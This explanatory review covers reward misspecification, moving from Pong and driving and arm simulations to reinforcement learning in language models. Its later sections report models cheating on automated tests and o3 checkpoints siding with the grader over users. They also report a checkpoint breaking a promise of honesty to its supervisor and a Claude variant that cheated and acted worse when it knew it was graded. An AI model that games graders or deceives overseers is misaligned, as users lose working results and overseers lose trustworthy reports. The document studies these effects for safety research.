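| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward to help an agent learn, not to measure the task better |
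| Incomplete description | The designer has not written down the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions in full |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning. Suppose a designer wants an agent that wins at Pong and is considering a reward for hitting the ball. For these comparisons, Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting.

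The hitting reward can rank a loss above a win. An agent that wins 21–0 and hits the ball twice in each rally gets a total reward of 42. An agent that loses 21–0 but returns the ball ten times before each miss gets 10 − 1 = 9 per rally, or 189 for the game, which is more than four times as much.

The check on risk tolerance compares a certain outcome B with a gamble that ends either well (C) or badly (A). It finds the probability of success, p, at which both have the same return:

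$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Let B be ten safe returns, after which the program stops the game. The gamble is an immediate steep shot that either wins the point (C) or loses it (A), after which the program also stops. Let p be the chance of winning at which the gamble is worth as much as B. Under the scoring reward, B is worth 0, C is worth 1 and A is worth −1, so p is 0.5. The agent should attack whenever it is more likely to win the point than lose it, which seems sensible. If the designer adds 0.05 per hit, B is worth 0.5, C 1.05 and A −0.95. This raises p to 0.725, so the agent should turn down a shot with a 70% chance of winning. Under the hitting reward, B is worth 10, C 1 and A 0, so the agent should turn down even a shot that is certain to win.

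The hitting reward is also missing an attribute, because it gives nothing for winning a point. But the same two comparisons would favour it if the agent were meant to give a human player long practice rallies.

### What gets written down

The CoastRunners case is a good reason to check whether anything in a new game reappears after the agent collects it, but it doesn't show how many racing games would produce the same result.

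Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020, from existing lists and contributions by other researchers. Dharna and colleagues chose 26, including 16 new accounts by the scientists involved. They mostly left out tests that researchers had staged to provoke bad behaviour, so the collection is better evidence that such behaviour occurs in ordinary work. But they were looking for surprises, and nobody counted the agents that learned what their designers wanted.

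Some failures probably also go unreported because they don't make good stories. If a bonus for hitting the ball made a Pong agent win by a slightly smaller margin, its designer might never notice. Knox and colleagues warn that subtle loopholes like this are hard to find by watching an agent. They saw no spectacular loopholes in the driving research they reviewed, and suggest that designers had removed them by trial and error before publishing.

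Retellings can also change the explanation of what went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, although OpenAI used only the game's own score. In the Brown University slides on shaping, the bicycle agent's problem comes from a bonus for balancing, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm blamed the reward for riding towards the goal. A designer who knew only the balancing version might check the wrong part of the reward.

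Studies that define their sample in advance give a better idea of how common faulty rewards are. The 16 failures among 30 participants come from such a study, though it covered only one small game and an hour's work. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and were confident that 13 used shaping. They examined 10 in detail, and for nine they could compare the return for a car that stays parked with the return for one that crashes halfway to its destination. The crash had the higher return in seven.

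## Evidence from driving simulators, simulated bodies and language models

In the main Pong comparison, the extra ball gained a reward and began to move differently. A driving experiment avoids this problem by changing only the reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents that steer a simulated car through traffic recorded on real roads. The agents had the same network design, training data and initial random seed.

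### Three rewards for one car

Each reward contains everything in the one before it. If a term in square brackets is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the rewards at each time step are

$$r_{\text{basic}} = -[\text{collision}] - [\text{off road}] - [\text{red light}]$$

$$r_{\text{minimal}} = r_{\text{basic}} - 0.2\,[\text{off route}] + 0.2\,[\text{progress}]$$

$$r_{\text{complete}} = r_{\text{minimal}} + 0.2\,[\text{comfort}] - 0.1\,[\text{speeding}] - 0.2\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{TTC}}{1.5}\right)$$

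Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until the car would hit something if everything kept its present speed. The penalty is zero at two seconds and about 0.07 at one second.

The agents scored almost the same on the benchmark's accuracy measure, averaging 96.7%, 97.3% and 97.4% over three training runs each, but they may still drive differently. Under the basic reward, a car that never moved would earn 0, the highest possible return, as long as nothing ran into it.

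The network is a kind of transformer. Its input has 280 pieces, which describe the car itself, the eight nearest road users, the road, the traffic lights and ten points along the planned route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues added up the attention weights by category in the first layer that processes these pieces. "Attention" here means these weights, whereas in the Pong studies it means saliency.

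| Part of the input | Share if every piece counted equally | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Road geometry | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| Other traffic | 14.3% | (in the row below) | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Everything else | 10.7% | 29.7% | 19.6% | 25.9% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

The jump from 7.1% to 33.5% is to be expected when an agent starts to earn reward for following a route. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that attention to the route follows the navigation content of the reward. But the route's share fell by half from the minimal reward to the complete one, even though the two have exactly the same navigation terms.

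The difficulty arises partly because the shares must add up to 100%. Suppose the route, the road and the traffic have weights of 4, 4 and 2 before the network scales them, so the route gets 40%. If training doubles the weight on traffic, the route's share falls to 33%, although its weight before scaling is still 4.

The same arithmetic applies to other traffic, which receives 4.2% of the minimal agent's attention and 5.6% of the complete agent's. Everything except the route makes up 66.5% of the minimal agent's attention and 83.6% of the complete agent's. If only the route's share had fallen and everything else had stayed in proportion, the share for other traffic would have risen to 5.3%. On these averages, the main difference between the two agents is that the complete agent attends less to the route, and there is little sign of a shift towards traffic in particular.

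The complete reward added three terms at once, for comfort, speed and time to collision, so it is also unclear which one caused the change. Finding out would require training an agent with each term separately.

### How many networks and how many roads

Each accuracy figure comes from three training runs, but the attention figures appear to come from one network per reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that the reward must explain the differences because the networks had the same design, data and seed. A shared seed gives the networks the same starting weights, but chance still affects the rest of training. Once two agents act differently, they get different experience, and small differences can grow. In Pong, agents trained with the same reward learned to use the displayed score in quite different ways. Without several networks per reward, there is no way to tell how much of the gap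 between 33.5% and 16.4% would appear between two networks trained on the same reward.

There is even less evidence on the basic agent. The other two agents drove in 50 scenarios each, for about 3,700 time steps, while the basic agent drove in only three, for 157 time steps, or about 16 seconds. It crashed in two, which is surprising for an agent with an accuracy near 97%. These scenarios may be unusually hard, or the test may have differed from the benchmark. In the one scenario with published figures for all three agents, the road's share was 47.6% for basic, 40.2% for minimal and 41.9% for complete, much closer together than the averages in the table.

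The 7.1% is therefore best treated as weak evidence. The difference between the minimal and complete agents was measured over far more driving, but it still comes from only two networks.

### Watching other traffic

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also asked whether the agents attend more to other traffic when a collision is near. They defined risk as 0 when the time to collision is three seconds or more, rising steadily to 1 at impact, and correlated this risk with the share of attention on other traffic.

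They calculated the correlation separately within each drive, because pooling all the drives can hide the effect. For example, risk might move between 0.6 and 0.8 in a city drive while attention to traffic moves between 4% and 5%, and risk might move between 0.1 and 0.3 in a suburban drive while attention moves between 6% and 7%. Attention rises with risk in each drive, but pooling the two gives a negative correlation because the riskier drive has lower attention overall.

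To average the correlations $\rho_i$ from $n$ drives, they used Fisher's transformation, which stretches out values near 1 and −1:

$$\bar\rho = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{arctanh}\rho_i\right)$$

For the complete agent, the average correlation was 0.29 over the 31 drives in which risk varied enough to measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.44. Pooling every time step from all 50 drives gave a correlation of only 0.09. The number of nearby road users explained almost none of the relationship. About 81% of the individual correlations were statistically significant, but this overstates the evidence because the time steps are a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

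The minimal agent also attends more to traffic as danger rises, at least in the 16 drives where the complete agent's response was strongest. This makes sense because both rewards include avoiding collisions. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute to the extra safety term a "vigilance prior", a higher level of attention to traffic even when nothing is close. This is plausible because a penalty for collisions alone gives an agent feedback only when it crashes, whereas the penalty on time to collision gives feedback in every near miss, so the agent has many more occasions to learn that other cars matter.

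The data support this idea only weakly. The complete agent had higher calm-phase attention in 16 of 26 drives, and the gap was absent or reversed in the other ten. If each drive were a coin toss, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in six. The reported average gap of 151% covers only the 16 favourable drives, and very small starting values inflate it, as in one drive where the figures were 4.2% and 0.6%.

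In the drives shown in detail, the gap appears from the first time step. Each simulation replays one second of recorded driving before the agent takes over, so both agents should start from the same scene. Later in the drive they may be in different places, so the gap at the start is more useful evidence.

The extra attention did not necessarily make the car safer. Eight of the complete agent's 50 drives ended early in a collision or off the road, while none of the minimal agent's did. This doesn't show that the safety term was harmful, since the complete agent had slightly higher accuracy on the full benchmark, but it is a good reason not to treat attention to traffic as a measure of safety. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say they are studying what the network represents and do not claim that attention explains its decisions. Researchers could test whether the agent relies on what it attends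 to by shifting the route points sideways, or removing a distant car, and checking whether the steering changes.

### A simulated arm that learns where to look

Beylier and colleagues extended their attention profiles to a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints. Its inputs are images and proprioception, the body's sense of its position and movement. They used PPO to train the network that controls the muscles.

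In one task, the arm has to reach for a joystick and use it to park a remote-controlled car. Early in training, most of the reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick, and the agent's attention to proprioception increased. Once the agent could reach the joystick, more of its reward came from parking the car, and its attention shifted to vision. As in Pong, the researchers measured every attention profile on the same inputs.

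The reward scheme stayed the same throughout, but the part of it that the agent was able to earn changed. This is a natural way for attention to develop, but time and skill changed along with the source of reward, so the result can't show that reward caused the shift. The text reports three agents for this task, while a figure caption reports ten.

The second task is closer to a controlled experiment. A screen shows a colour, and the arm has four seconds to press the button of that colour. When the buttons stayed in the same places, agents attended more to proprioception than to vision. They could read the colour from the screen and reach for the button from memory. Beylier and colleagues then trained another ten agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. These agents attended significantly more to the buttons than the first group did (p = 0.009).

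Their scores were also far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons. The researchers attributed the gap to the harder task. But this means they compared agents that had mastered a task with agents that mostly had not, so the extra attention may be partly due to an earlier stage of learning. When the researchers repeated the measurement with gradient saliency, attention to the buttons was again higher on average, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

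Both versions rewarded the agent for pressing the correct button. As with the opponent's paddle in Pong, the reward did not specify how the agent should find its target, and a regularity in the environment determined the method. Moving the buttons after an agent has trained with fixed ones would show directly whether it reaches from memory.

### When the graded event is a passed test

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark. For example, a model writes a program, an automatic grader runs some tests, and the model earns a reward if they pass. The developer wants a program that works, so rewarding passed tests is roughly like rewarding an agent for hitting the ball when the aim is to win the point, although a hit helps to win the point while a passed test is only evidence that the program works. In both cases, the agent may learn to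 earn the reward without achieving the aim. The security startup Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, warns that models often learn to cheat in this way during training, when the reward depends on a check and not on the work itself. In its tests of current models, the rate of such cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to double figures for several others.

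A model that cheats on a test may have picked up a habit that happened to earn reward, or it may work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. The question of which explanation is correct is a testable form of the dispute over whether reward becomes the agent's aim. In ordinary training, a model that aims for a high grade behaves the same as one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards good work.

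In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might favour double quotation marks and users single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks.

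Let $p$ be how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other authority doesn't, and let $q$ be how often it uses the same style when their preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure sensitive to changes when a style is already very common or very rare.

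In early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. A model could likewise follow the grader because it treated the grader's preference as evidence of what users want. Adding a second authority that disagrees with the first rules out that explanation. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

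They then tested checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints are only better at absorbing documents.

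One result comes from a setting where the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader said to reward completion | Breaks promise: grader said to reward honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. So the documents about a grader that rewards completion changed little, and most of the effect came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both made honesty more prominent.

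This tests reliance directly, as moving the opponent's paddle does in Pong. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, because on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

In a more direct test of the effect of training, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, while the original shifted by 33.

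It is unclear how general this effect is. The o3 results come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. The effect may depend on the model or on how it was trained, or the model may not have learned the documents well enough. Højmark and colleagues found that their own models often failed to recall the documents in some settings. Either way, training on automatically graded tasks does not seem to always produce reward-seeking.

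### Why variety in training might matter

An agent trained on Pong has one game and one reward, so it only needs a habit that suits that game. Language models train on many tasks, and *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A calculation with invented figures shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each update multiplies the frequency of a successful strategy by 1.01, relative to everything else. A habit specific to one task starts at 10%, and working out what the grader rewards starts at 0.01%. With 1,000 updates on a single task, both grow by the same factor, so the habit stays a thousand times as common. If the 1,000 updates are instead spread evenly over 100 tasks, each with its own habit, each habit gets ten updates and grows by about 10%. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, so it gets all 1,000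 updates and grows about 21,000-fold, which makes it roughly 19 times as common as the habit for any given task.

*Physics of RL* bases the hypothesis on a toy model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even when it starts out much rarer.

This argument has a gap, because doing what the user asked also works across tasks and is probably far more common at the start than reasoning about graders. Variety gives both strategies the same advantage over narrow habits. Reward-seeking can overtake honest work only if it earns more reward, which happens only where the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. The hypothesis is therefore more worrying when a varied set of tasks has many faulty graders than when it has good ones.

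Arguments of this kind have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for testing them by measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

### Does the reward change features inside a language model?

The ideal experiment would train copies of one language model on different rewards and compare the same internal features in each. Two pieces of work come close to this.

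*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives a formula for how the average level $T$ of any trait changes in one training step:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that response's probability. If 40% of responses show a trait and training makes them 10% more likely on average, 44% of responses will then show it.

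In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with someone else's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned a reward. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10% to 90%. When it had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Following the suggestion is a shortcut, much like relying on the opponent's paddle, and the model learned it even though the reward was correct throughout training.

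The researchers also trained a model on arithmetic word problems and tracked its internal features during training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. The formula again closely matched the changes they measured. But they trained only the layers above the one they were measuring, so any given text would produce the same features before and after training. The averages changed because reward led the model to write different text, not because the network represented its input differently. They also used the same reward throughout.

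The other study, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues, is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. Using linear probes, the researchers found that the model represented training tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from tasks that were hard to cheat on, and that the difference grew during training. When they pushed the network's activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. As with the maze-solving agent, the intervention is stronger evidence than the probes. The tasks differed in how faulty their rewards were, but one model learned from all of them, so the comparison doesn't show what a model trained only on sound rewards would have represented.

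### Where the comparison with Pong breaks down

A Pong network starts with random filters and has no representation of a ball or a reward. A language model has already been trained on text about tests, examiners and AI training before it receives its first reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a concept of the grader that the model already has. For the same reason, researchers can also use documents to change the model's beliefs and thereby its behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues did, whereas a Pong agent could not learn from a document that hits are now worth more than points.

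Language models can also encounter descriptions of the grader while they work. Højmark and colleagues report a case in which a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint detected the mismatch and disregarded the user's request. The nearest equivalent in games is a network that receives its reward scheme as an input, but researchers have to build in that input.

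The same trained model may behave well or badly depending on whether it thinks it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks. On questions unrelated to grading, such as a request for help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a less obvious effect, in which models prone to reasoning about their tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

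Finally, an attention profile needs a list of objects, which is short and obvious in Pong. The input in the driving study could still be sorted into a few categories. The choice of list matters even in such tasks. Beylier and colleagues divided the images in the arm's car-parking task in four ways, from whole objects down to individual shapes. They found that the error that distorted the profile most was leaving out an object when the list was coarsest, and mislabelling when it was finest. Beylier and colleagues also warn that a list of objects can miss relations such as distance and speed. For a language model, nobody has a complete list to start from. "What the grader wants" has no fixed place in the text, and the model may infer it from the whole task. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features from the network's own activity, but people then have to work out what each feature means.
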